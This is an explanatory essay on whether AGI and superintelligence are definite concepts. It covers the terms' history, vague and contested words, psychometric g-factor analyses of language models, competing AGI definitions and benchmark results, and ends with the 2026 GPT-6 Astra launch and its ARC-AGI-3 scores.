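# Is superintelligence a well-defined end state? The concept compared with general intelligence

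## What the two terms were meant to name

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that matches people at most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence means a machine that greatly exceeds people in virtually all cognitive domains, where a domain is any class of problems on which one can compare performance, such as chess or forecasting. Both terms describe a level of ability and don't specify a design. Companies use them to describe goals, critics use them to describe dangers, and lawyers have started to treat them as categories. Yet people who use the terms every day disagree about whether either one refers to anything definite. They also disagree about whether the development of minds would stop at superintelligence or continue past it.

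### Where the words came from

The ambition to build general intelligence is older than either term. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, quotes a 1958 speech in which Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that machines would soon handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind had taken on.

The statistician I. J. Good defined the higher level in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1964). He called a machine "ultraintelligent" if it could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He wanted the definition for an argument about machine design. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would far surpass every human designer. It could therefore design better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow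 and leave human intelligence far behind. The definition is stricter than necessary for this argument, since a machine that was superb at designing machines but bad at poetry could start the same process.

By the end of the 1960s, according to Roitblat, most researchers had largely given up on the full range of human problems and were working on specific ones, preferably ones with economic value. The successful chess programs, for example, searched a tree of moves and countermoves, which computers do well, but nothing in that method carried over to diagnosing a patient or writing a letter. Systems that are good at one task or a small group of tasks were later called "narrow AI".

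Gubrud (1997) used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about arms races. He meant machines that equal or surpass the human brain in speed and complexity, reason with general knowledge, and can serve in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. They did not have to be conscious. Gubrud cared that they could replace people in jobs from running a mine to planning a battle, because a war machine could then run itself. He expected real systems to develop in odd and uneven forms and to bypass human equivalence altogether.

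Hardly anyone noticed the phrase, and it was coined again around 2002, when the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities. Their working title was "Real AI", but Goertzel thought this too provocative because narrow AI is real AI too, as he explained in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel gives two reasons for rejecting the existing term "strong AI". Its opposite, "weak AI", seemed an unkind label for the chess computer Deep Blue, and philosophers already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether machines have minds. He also had reservations about the new name, conceding that no real intelligence will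 ever be totally general, since every real system solves some kinds of problem better than others.

The sense of "superintelligence" that matters here comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, first written in 1997, Bostrom (1998) defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and his 2014 book *Superintelligence* made a close variant the standard definition. He said that companies and the scientific community do not qualify. They can do things that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and they are worse than a single brain at many things, such as holding a real-time conversation in the case of the scientific community.

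Good and Bostrom each began with a definition, while the name AGI, in the form that caught on, began with a complaint about narrower systems. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence, argued in Dwarkesh Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever* that the term exists mainly as a reaction to "narrow AI", and much less because it is an essential "descriptor of some end state of intelligence". In his account, people were dissatisfied that a chess program could beat Kasparov but do nothing else, so they asked for an AI that could do all the things.

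This seems right about the name, and Goertzel's story about the book title supports it, but it oversimplifies the idea. Gubrud's definition sets a condition that a machine must meet without mentioning narrow systems, and Simon had the aim decades before anyone needed a contrast with them. Still, most people took the name to mean "not narrow", which rules out Deep Blue but doesn't specify how many tasks a system must handle, or how well, before it counts as general.

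### Vague words and contested words

A word can fall short of being definite in two different ways, and arguments about AGI tend to slide from one to the other.

Vagueness is the milder problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, philosophers widely agree that a term is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases. "Tall" is a standard example. Everybody measures height on the same scale, and only the cut-off is unclear. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses a man of 180 cm as its borderline case and treats the question of whether he is tall as having no absolute answer. A later version of the Stanford entry points out that "tall" also depends on a comparison group, so the same height can be tall in one population and ordinary in another. Once two people agree on the group, though, they can disagree only about where to draw the line, and choosing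 arbitrarily would do little harm.

"Healthy" is a contested term because people judge it by rival criteria. Two doctors could compare a woman who controls her diabetes with insulin and runs marathons with a man who has no diagnosis but gets out of breath on the stairs. They could agree on every measurement of both patients and still disagree about which one is healthier, because one looks for the absence of disease and the other looks at what a body can do. Better instruments would not settle the disagreement. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, put intelligence in the same class as health because both words involve judgements about which abilities are worth having.

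The philosopher Gallie (1956) gave the classic treatment of such words in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, with art and democracy in mind. He imagined a bowling game, a bit like skittles, with no points and no official judges. The title of "champions" goes to whichever team people think plays the game best. Every team needs some of each skill, but one relies mainly on speed, another on direction, and others on swerve or spin. Each team's supporters weight these qualities differently and sincerely call their own side the champions. The teams therefore compete both for the title and over what it should reward.

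Gallie drew several conditions from this. The concept must credit someone with a valued achievement. The achievement must have several parts, which people can rank in different orders without absurdity. Changing circumstances must be able to alter what counts as achieving it, in ways nobody can specify in advance. The people using the concept must also know that others contest their use of it, and have some grasp of the others' criteria.

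AGI easily meets most of these criteria. Many people prize it as an achievement, and it has many parts. People rank those parts differently, as METR's *AGI* shows in a short survey of definitions by a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A Google DeepMind framework grades systems by the share of skilled humans they outperform. Other definitions use economic results instead of ability, such as $100 billion in profits or world economic growth of 10%. The concept also changes with circumstances, and chess is again an example. Roitblat recalls that in 1979 the writer Douglas Hofstadter argued that winning at chess would require general intelligence. Then tree search won at chess, and people stopped counting chess as evidence of generality. Enthusiasts often complain that this is moving the goalposts,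 and sometimes it is. On Gallie's view, it is also what one should expect of such a concept, because people learned something about chess that they had not known when they set the test.

The first difficulty is the requirement that users know about the dispute. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe an "illusion of consensus" in which the word AGI has become so familiar that people wrongly assume they share a meaning and a goal. They think the vast majority of references to AGI involve this illusion. If they are right, much everyday talk of AGI does not count as a proper contest, because the speakers do not know there is a dispute.

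Gallie worried about a neighbouring case, in which the bowling teams are wrong to think that they all play the same game, and "the champions" is one label for several unrelated skills. He called such a concept radically confused. To show that a concept is merely contested, he said, one has to trace the rival uses back to an original example whose authority everyone accepts, and make it plausible that competition between the uses helps to carry the original achievement forward. For AGI the obvious shared example is the human mind, with its ability to turn to almost anything. Definitions based on tasks or skills recognisably descend from that example, but the profit definition does not, because a narrow system that traded shares brilliantly might earn $100 billion and be unable to do anything else. "AGI" in that sense is best treated as a separate concept with the same name. It is much less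 clear whether competition among the remaining definitions helps the field, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think it does harm. They would rather researchers dropped AGI as the field's guiding goal and worked towards several specific ones.

These words still have meaning. A vague word has clear cases. A man of 210 cm is tall and a man of 150 cm is not, so "look for the tall one" is useful advice at a railway station. A contested word also has clear cases, where all the rival criteria give the same answer. By any of the usual criteria, a fit young athlete with no illness is healthy and a pocket calculator is not an AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues strongly oppose AGI as a goal, but they say that they do not regard contested topics as problematic in themselves. They cite privacy, where some scholars think that disagreement about the meaning has helped the concept keep up with new technology.

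Fixing a vague term is different from fixing one whose meaning is disputed. A legislature can make "adult" precise by setting an age, and although the number is a little arbitrary, choosing it doesn't settle a dispute about what adulthood is. A legislature that defines "healthy" as "free of diagnosed disease" takes a side between doctors who disagree about what health is. Any precise definition of AGI similarly takes a side by deciding which abilities count and how much.

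The essay *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, from Keep the Future Human, criticises the idea of "human-level" AI on two grounds. The first is that people differ enormously at any given kind of cognitive work, so there is no single human level. This is mostly a problem of whom to measure and where on a scale to put the mark. The second is that intelligence has no single scale, because it has many dimensions and a machine can be far above people on one and below them on another. The essay keeps the terms anyway, on the ground that people need names for the levels at which AI starts to affect society differently. That is a reasonable use for a term even when its boundaries are imprecise.

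### Thresholds and endpoints

Superintelligence would not necessarily be an end state even if its definition were perfectly precise.

A threshold is the lowest level at which a term begins to apply. An endpoint is a level or state beyond which no improvement, or no further change, is possible. A term can have a precise threshold without implying an endpoint. A surveyor can check any mountain against the description "above 4,000 metres", which fits both the Matterhorn and Everest, though Everest is almost twice as high. The description doesn't indicate which mountain is the highest, and it would work just as well on a planet whose mountains had no upper limit. A term can also have a blurred threshold on a scale with an exact endpoint. There is no precise temperature at which something becomes cold, but the lowest possible temperature is absolute zero.

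The possibility of a smarter system does not make superintelligence ill-defined, just as the possibility of a higher mountain does not make "above 4,000 metres" ill-defined. However, being able to say when a system becomes superintelligent does not establish where the process of increasing intelligence ends.

The original definitions all set thresholds. Good's is the clearest example, because his argument depends on the first ultraintelligent machine having better successors. He wondered whether it would be right to dismantle such a machine once it became obsolete, and no smarter machine could make one at the endpoint of intelligence obsolete. Bostrom's "much smarter than the best human brains" also sets a minimum. Keep the Future Human describes a "bare baseline" for superintelligence, a large number of AGIs that each outdo the top human experts and run at a hundred times human speed, and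 adds that "it goes up from there."

The impression of an endpoint comes partly from phrases that sound final but describe only what humans need to do or can see. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that humans need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The machines themselves would go on inventing. Gubrud discusses the "technological singularity", an acceleration of progress that some writers compare to a horizon. A horizon is a limit on what an observer can see, so the comparison doesn't imply that progress stops there.

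These definitions alone don't make superintelligence an end state, and calling a mind "finished" can mean at least three things. A mind is *maximal* if no better mind is possible. It is *stable* if, on examining itself, it sees no reason to change its goals or its way of deciding. It is *complete* if it has nothing left to learn. These properties need not occur together, although people who picture a finished superintelligence usually picture all three. For example, a dull and complacent mind could be stable, and the best possible mind would still have to learn the streets of an unfamiliar city.

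## Whether general intelligence is a single property

A mind can be maximal only if minds can be ranked from worse to better. The usual picture of AI progress, in which systems advance along a single scale from narrow AI to AGI to superintelligence, also assumes such a ranking. If general intelligence is a single quantity, "AGI" is a vague term like "tall", and people who disagree about it only have to agree on a threshold. If it isn't, "AGI" is more like "healthy", and there may be no fact about which of two very different systems is more intelligent.

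### Too many goals to list or weigh

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the view that intelligence can be ranked on a single scale. They define intelligence, in terms most AI researchers would recognise, as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence.

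Their next premise is that an agent can have a lot of this capacity for one kind of goal and very little for another. The best chess program can't navigate to city hall, and a self-driving car can't make a legal chess move even with a board in front of its camera.

Another problem is that there are many kinds of goal and environment, and no definitive way to divide them into a list. Someone who counts recognising faces, recognising voices and reading handwriting as three tasks, but all of mathematics as one, will have a list that favours systems with good perception. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that leaving perception off would be no better, because that would exclude a large part of human cognition and much of what AI researchers have worked on.

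Measuring general intelligence against a fixed list still requires deciding how much each item counts. Chilson and Schwitzgebel imagine someone who sorts all of cognition into types of task, weights each type by importance, tests a system on every one, and combines the results with a formula that penalises gross incompetence. There would always be another model, about as plausible, that gave the same system a very different score. They conclude that general intelligence is a matter of degree along an enormous number of dimensions, and that any single number for it is an artificial composite. They would drop the sequence of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence, and instead expect "strange intelligence", which is superhuman at some tasks and poor at others in patterns that no person shows.

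This argument is convincing against precise scores but less so against rough comparisons. Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible metric. No sensible list of goals would put Deep Blue ahead of a ten-year-old, even though nobody can list every goal. The weights given to different goals decide the ranking only when each system is better at something that matters.

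### Specialised brains and universal machines

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, said on a podcast in December 2025 that there is no such thing as general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He said that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised: "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion."

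In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation, LeCun gives examples of things that people do badly. A $30 gadget can beat most people at chess. People once made careers out of filling in tables of logarithms, which computers now do far better. Characters in old science fiction tested a robot's intelligence by asking it for a symbolic integral, which turned out to be hard for humans but not very hard computationally. LeCun thinks that evolution equipped us with what our species needed to survive, and that we mistake those abilities for the full range of intelligence.

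These examples show that people are not good at every task. LeCun also makes the stronger claim that nothing could be, citing the "no free lunch" theorems of machine learning. For example, suppose a learner sees the first nine digits of a string of 0s and 1s and has to guess the tenth. For every nine-digit beginning, one string continues with 0 and one with 1, so any rule for guessing is right for exactly half of the 1,024 possible strings. A learner that beats chance on some kinds of string must therefore do worse than chance on others.

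LeCun also draws on the history of AI. In the 1950s Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote a program called the General Problem Solver, on the principle that a machine can solve any problem if it can search through possible answers and check each one. But a problem can have too many possible answers to check. A salesman who wants the shortest round trip through 20 cities has about 60 million billion routes to choose from. LeCun concludes that no system can solve every problem, so every system has to specialise.

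Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it learns. But he held that a general system's architecture can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains and large AI models are "approximate Turing Machines". He also drew the opposite lesson from the chess example, saying it was impressive that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all, along with science and the 747.

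Hassabis's distinction answers the objection based on the theorem. The count weights all 1,024 strings equally, and most long strings are patternless noise, but the world does have patterns. A system could be unable to predict noise and still be able to learn any useful regularity, and most people would call it general. Much of the disagreement is therefore about wording. LeCun has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains, and he told Manyika that "it's the word general that I just don't agree with".

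### What universality proves

Hassabis uses the comparison with Turing machines to argue that brains really are general. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to fixed rules. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that a single such machine can imitate any other if its tape contains a description of that other machine. Ordinary computers are universal in this sense, apart from their limited memory, and so is a person with a pencil, enough paper and enough time.

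Computational universality is rather easy to achieve. An office computer from 1990 has it, and with enough extra memory and time could run any of today's language models. Yet nobody thinks such a computer had general intelligence, since it had no way of finding the right program to run.

Hassabis did speak of learning and not just of computing. But no program can learn every computable pattern, even with unlimited time. For any program that predicts the next digit of a binary string, a computer can generate a string by running the program at each step and writing down the opposite of its prediction. That string is computable, and the predictor gets every digit wrong. A better predictor might learn this string, but the same method produces another string that defeats the better one. Such strings are contrived, and they don't show that there is any natural regularity that people can't learn,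 but they do show that "anything computable" is too strong. A more modest claim remains, about which patterns a brain can learn from the data and time it has, and LeCun's doubts were about that claim.

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of the theory of quantum computing, goes further than Hassabis. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that any other being can understand. If an explanation took too much time or memory to grasp, people could overcome that with notebooks, computers and eventually improved brains. Deutsch sees no room for any other kind of obstacle, because a person can follow any computation step by step. In his view, claiming that another kind exists amounts to saying that part of the world is inexplicable, which he considers comparable to believing in the supernatural.

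Deutsch holds that generality is all-or-nothing, and he compares it with number systems. Some ancient systems could represent numbers only up to a limit, while a place-value system can represent every number, so no system can be more universal. If he is right, general intelligence is a single property with a sharp threshold that our ancestors crossed long ago, and a superintelligence could surpass us only in speed and memory.

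The argument is weakest where it moves from computing to explaining. Every office computer can follow any computation step by step, but Deutsch doesn't think this makes it an explainer. He thinks creating explanations takes a kind of program that nobody knew how to write when he made the argument. So Turing universality can't be what makes people universal explainers, and the claim that they are needs its own evidence. The best evidence is the history of science, in which people have explained quasars and genes with brains that evolved for neither. But explanations that nobody has found leave no record, so this history can't show that none are beyond us. Following the steps of a computation also doesn't amount to understanding it. The philosopher John Searle illustrated this in 1980 with a man who answers questions in Chinese by looking up rules in a book, without knowing what any of it means.

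A difference in "only speed and memory" can also be very large. A language model with 100 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, typically does about 200 billion additions and multiplications to produce one fragment of a word. A person doing one per second, without sleeping, would need more than 6,000 years. And two computers with the same speed and memory can perform very differently if one has a better algorithm. Deutsch could answer that a better algorithm is just more knowledge, which any universal explainer can acquire. Even if that is right, an employer assessing whether a system can do a job, or a government assessing whether it is dangerous, cares about what it can do this year.

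### The human g factor

So universality doesn't supply the single scale that Chilson and Schwitzgebel say is missing. But their argument is conditional, since they write that a single scale loses a huge amount of information *to the extent that* different abilities correlate weakly. Economists similarly have no single correct basket of goods for measuring inflation, but the choice of basket matters little in a year when nearly all prices rise by about the same percentage. In the same way, the choice of tasks and weights would hardly matter if whoever did better at one task reliably did better at all the others.

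Psychologists have studied the human version of this question since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that scores on very different mental tests correlate positively. He proposed a single underlying factor, *g*, to explain these correlations. His observation has held up well. People with better verbal skills tend to have better memories and spatial skills. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between tests at roughly 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

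Factor analysis uses such correlations to measure how much the tests have in common. A researcher gives the same tests to many people, puts the scores on a common scale and works out the correlation for every pair of tests. The researcher then finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation between people as possible. (Strictly, this is a close relative called principal component analysis. Factor analysis proper uses only the variation that the tests share.) If *n* tests all correlate with one another at *r*, this sum accounts for (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* of the variation. That is 8% for twelve unrelated tests, the same as a single test's share, and 54% for twelve tests that correlate at 0.5. According to Ilić and Gignac, the general factor usually accounts for 40 to 50% in human samples.

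Researchers still disagree about why scores on different mental tests correlate. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes psychometric *g*, the statistical regularity, from psychological *g*, a single mental capacity that produces it. The regularity can exist without the capacity. Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that if each test draws on a sample of many small, independent mental processes, any two tests will share some of them, so all the scores will correlate even though no one process is at work in every test. Another theory is that abilities help each other grow. For example, reading enlarges a child's vocabulary, and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier.

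The *g* factor describes how the members of a population differ, so a single person or machine doesn't have one. It also doesn't require a high level of ability, since researchers have found a general factor in dogs and orangutans. As Ilić and Gignac note, most computer scientists use "AGI" to mean something different, a level that a system reaches.

### A common factor in AI systems

Ilić and Gignac applied the method to language models. In March 2024 they downloaded the test scores of 3,862 models from a public repository and discarded models that were too similar to each other, leaving 591. Scores on the twelve tests all correlated positively, at 0.73 on average, and a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance, well above the human figure.

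They declined to call this general intelligence. The tests covered language, knowledge and mathematics but not spatial ability, short-term memory or speed, and a narrow set of tests tends to inflate a common factor. They also left open whether the models show intelligence or only achievement, like that of a student who has seen many similar exam questions. The AI researcher François Chollet has long made a related objection, that a system with enough training data can become skilled at a test without having any general ability.

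Several later studies have found the same pattern. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, studied base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. Krakauer used a handful of well-known models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used the same firm's July 2026 leaderboard.

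| Study | Models | Tests | Variance on the first dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | nearly 80% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 (counting settings of one model separately) | 12 | 79% |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the studies use different tests and different versions of the method. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives a lower figure, about half, for a wider collection of benchmarks.

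Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also publishes an index that combines dozens of benchmarks into one number per model. The method, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), gives each model one capability level and each benchmark one difficulty level, choosing the values that best fit all the known scores. This lets researchers compare models that never took the same tests. Because the method assumes a single ability from the start, the index is not independent evidence that one exists. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own domain.

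### Why the scores might rise together

Suppose a school tests all its pupils, aged six to eleven, on reading, arithmetic and the long jump. All three results will correlate strongly, because older children do better than younger ones on each test. A factor analysis would find a strong general factor that mostly reflected age.

Similarly, later language models tend to be larger and better trained, and they beat earlier ones at nearly everything. Zhu found that release date accounts for about half of the variation in the leading factor. Adjusting every score for release date reduced that factor's share of what the tests have in common from about 75% to about 60%. The same kind of adjustment reduced Krakauer's figure from 90% to 77%. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in an older leaderboard was largely a stand-in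 for model size. So the factor shrinks when researchers allow for age or size, but a large factor remains in Zhu's and Krakauer's data. The adjustment may go too far, since, as Zhu observes, part of what it removes is real progress.

The models are also not independent cases in the way that people are. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 entries on a public leaderboard and points out that many are adjusted, merged or compressed versions of a few originals. Counting every entry therefore overstates the number of independent cases. Ilić and Gignac reduced this problem by discarding 85% of their sample, but the remaining models are still similar because developers train nearly all large language models on overlapping text from the internet, with much the same basic design.

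Even if a single factor perfectly explained models' benchmark scores, the reason for that factor would still be unclear. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one ability underlies performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and must be improved separately, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

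After removing the general dimension, Epoch AI found a second one that ran from models good at operating computers and doing office tasks to models good at vision and hard mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models clustered at the computer-use end. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, in which a model works through a programming task by itself, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. This is some evidence for the contingent explanation, though Epoch AI calls it weak, and the second dimension was only borderline significant. A better test would use an unusual task that no developer had trained for. If models' scores on it closely followed the general dimension, that would favour the deep explanation. Such a task is hard to identify because outsiders don't know what the models saw in training.

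Other attempts to find structure beyond the general factor have had mixed results. Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and tried to predict its scores from the other eleven. Three factors predicted modestly better than one with simple linear methods, but one factor did better with methods based on decision trees. Hardy and colleagues favour a structure with a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark.

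Krakauer goes further, claiming that once the general factor is removed, being good at one thing comes at the expense of another. He reports that the remaining correlations between five benchmarks were mostly negative and averaged −0.24. But when five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the general factor, as these did, removing it forces the remaining correlations to average about −0.25, whatever the models are like. The negative average is therefore not evidence of a trade-off, though the pattern of which benchmarks still correlate positively may mean something.

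This puts Chilson and Schwitzgebel's condition in doubt for language models. The models' abilities on standard benchmarks do not correlate weakly, and most reasonable weightings will rank an old small model below a new large one. Chilson and Schwitzgebel could fairly reply that standard benchmarks cover a tiny part of the range of goals and leave out tasks such as grasping objects and finding the way to city hall. A factor that ranks language models against each other also doesn't put people on the same scale. Most adults find simple visual puzzles easy and graduate-level physics impossible, and for years roughly the opposite was true of many language models.

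### Measuring generality by itself

In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (2021), José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed a measure that doesn't need a population and is meant to separate how general a system is from how capable it is.

One way to separate capability from generality is to sort tasks by difficulty and measure the proportion a system solves at each level. Plotted as a curve, this proportion normally starts high and falls as the tasks get harder. The area under the curve is the system's capability, and its generality depends on the curve's shape. A perfectly general system solves every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it, so its curve drops straight to zero at that point.

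On a test with ten levels of difficulty and the same number of tasks at each level, one system might solve every task in the five easiest levels and none in the others, while another solves half of the tasks at every level. The two systems are equally capable because both solve half of all the tasks, but the first is far more general. The second system's results are those of a specialist, which solves the hard tasks in its own field and fails the easy ones in every other field.

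This answers LeCun fairly well. A system with limited resources can't solve everything, but it can still be general up to the level it reaches. It also differs from Deutsch's view, since it makes generality a matter of degree, and a modest system can have more of it than a powerful one. When Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measure to people, other animals and AI systems, they found that generality and capability don't always go together, as some very specialised agents were highly capable.

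The result depends heavily on how one measures difficulty. If a task counts as hard when most people fail it, multiplying ten-digit numbers is hard and recognising a cup from an odd angle is easy. A machine that multiplies perfectly but often fails to recognise the cup will have a lopsided curve and look like a specialist. On a scale based on how often machines fail, people would look like the specialists. A more neutral scale might use the amount of computation needed to find a solution, but for most real tasks nobody knows how to calculate that. Even with such a scale, someone has to choose which tasks to include at each level, and a test full of language puzzles will make a language model look more general than a test that includes folding laundry.

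## Human level as a threshold for AGI

Most definitions of AGI avoid the need for a neutral scale by counting a machine as AGI once it does as well as a person. This standard is hard to apply because the person could be a school-leaver or a professor of law, and "as well" could refer to jobs, test scores or how quickly someone learns a new game. In September 2026, two of the best-known people in the industry said that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so the main definitions can be applied to a single case.

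### Four criteria

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". The Google DeepMind paper *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) notes two strengths of this definition. It applies regardless of how the machine works inside, and economic value is something one can at least try to measure. But the paper also notes that some abilities people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no clear price, and that a machine might be capable of a job that the law keeps it from doing.

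Another problem with the charter's definition is that the economy changes. In 1800 most workers in most countries farmed, so an autonomous machine that could only farm might have met the definition, though nobody would call it general. The definition requires a general system today only because people now earn money in so many different ways.

Morris and colleagues replace the single threshold with a series of levels. They grade a system on each task against adults who have the relevant skill. For example, they would compare its English prose with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. "Competent AGI" reaches at least the 50th percentile of such adults on most cognitive tasks, "Expert AGI" the 90th and "Exceptional AGI" the 99th. "Emerging AGI", the level below these, is about equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better, and they put the ChatGPT of 2023 there. They count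 learning new skills but not physical tasks. Morris and colleagues think that Competent AGI matches most earlier definitions best, and that the definition in OpenAI's charter, though it also sounds like "human level", is closer to Exceptional AGI, two levels higher.

The word "skilled" makes a large difference to the threshold. The median adult can't write a computer program or translate from Japanese, so a machine needs very little ability to match them at these tasks, but much more to match the median programmer or translator. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) blurs this difference by defining AGI as median human level on most cognitive tasks and giving Competent AGI as the equivalent. If the list of tasks included many professional ones, no human would reach Competent AGI, because nobody matches the median professional in law, chemistry, musical composition and air traffic control at once.

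Nobody can yet reliably work out a system's level. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the levels, finds that existing tests don't cover all of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, start from psychology. To count as AGI, a system needs at least "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Their list of abilities comes from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists built up from a century of factor analysis and that underlies most modern intelligence tests. Each of ten abilities earns up to 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI. They published scores for two OpenAI models:

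| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

An advantage of this approach is that psychologists drew up the list before anyone was arguing about AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reviews such definitions and observes that a developer can't pass by excelling at a favourable subset. It also finds a gap, because Hendrycks and colleagues don't specify whether showing an ability when prompted is enough.

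Hendrycks and colleagues gave the ten abilities equal weight to reward breadth, and they grant that other weightings could be reasonable. GPT-5 has 36 out of 40 points (90%) on knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning, but only 21 out of 60 (35%) on the other six abilities. Different weights could therefore make it appear much closer to AGI or much further from it, but they wouldn't change the threshold, because a system needs full marks on every ability to reach 100 points.

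A perfect score on every ability is a very high threshold. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered all the tested abilities, which is more than having a degree. A blind professor of mathematics would lose the points for visual processing and some for working memory, but nobody would conclude that she lacked general intelligence. A perfect score may well be sufficient for AGI, but it can't be necessary for general intelligence.

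*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) develops co-author Yann LeCun's view that human intelligence is specialised. The paper sorts definitions of AGI by which tasks count and by whether a system must be able to *do* them straight away or to *learn* them. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that definitions covering every computable task fail because no finite system could satisfy them, and that definitions covering only human tasks fail because those aren't general. They would drop AGI as a goal and aim for a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks outside the human range. They would judge such a system by how fast it learns new skills.

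Goldfeder and colleagues think the speed of learning new tasks gives a clear metric, whereas testing the charter's definition would require checking an ever-growing list of tasks. Their metric is less clear than they suggest, because someone still has to pick the new tasks. Speed could also be measured in hours, attempts or electricity used, and the fastest learner on one measure might be the slowest on another. They also leave "utility" undefined and mention economic value as one option, which would bring back the charter's difficulties. Finally, a system that could learn to outperform people at everything they do would be well beyond what most people mean by AGI.

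### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September 2026 with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in an interview that people may look back on this period as the time when AGI was created. He added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived". A week after the launch, the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared the system with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. The society, which represents researchers in the field, pointed out that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

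Astra's most relevant success was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and then reach it. ARC Prize, which runs the test, scored Astra at 62.7% on its standard setup, which treats all companies' models alike, and at 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. The higher figure may be the fairer comparison with people, who also remember their earlier thoughts as they play. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also compares the number of actions players take, as a measure of how much experience of a new environment they need. Astra took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

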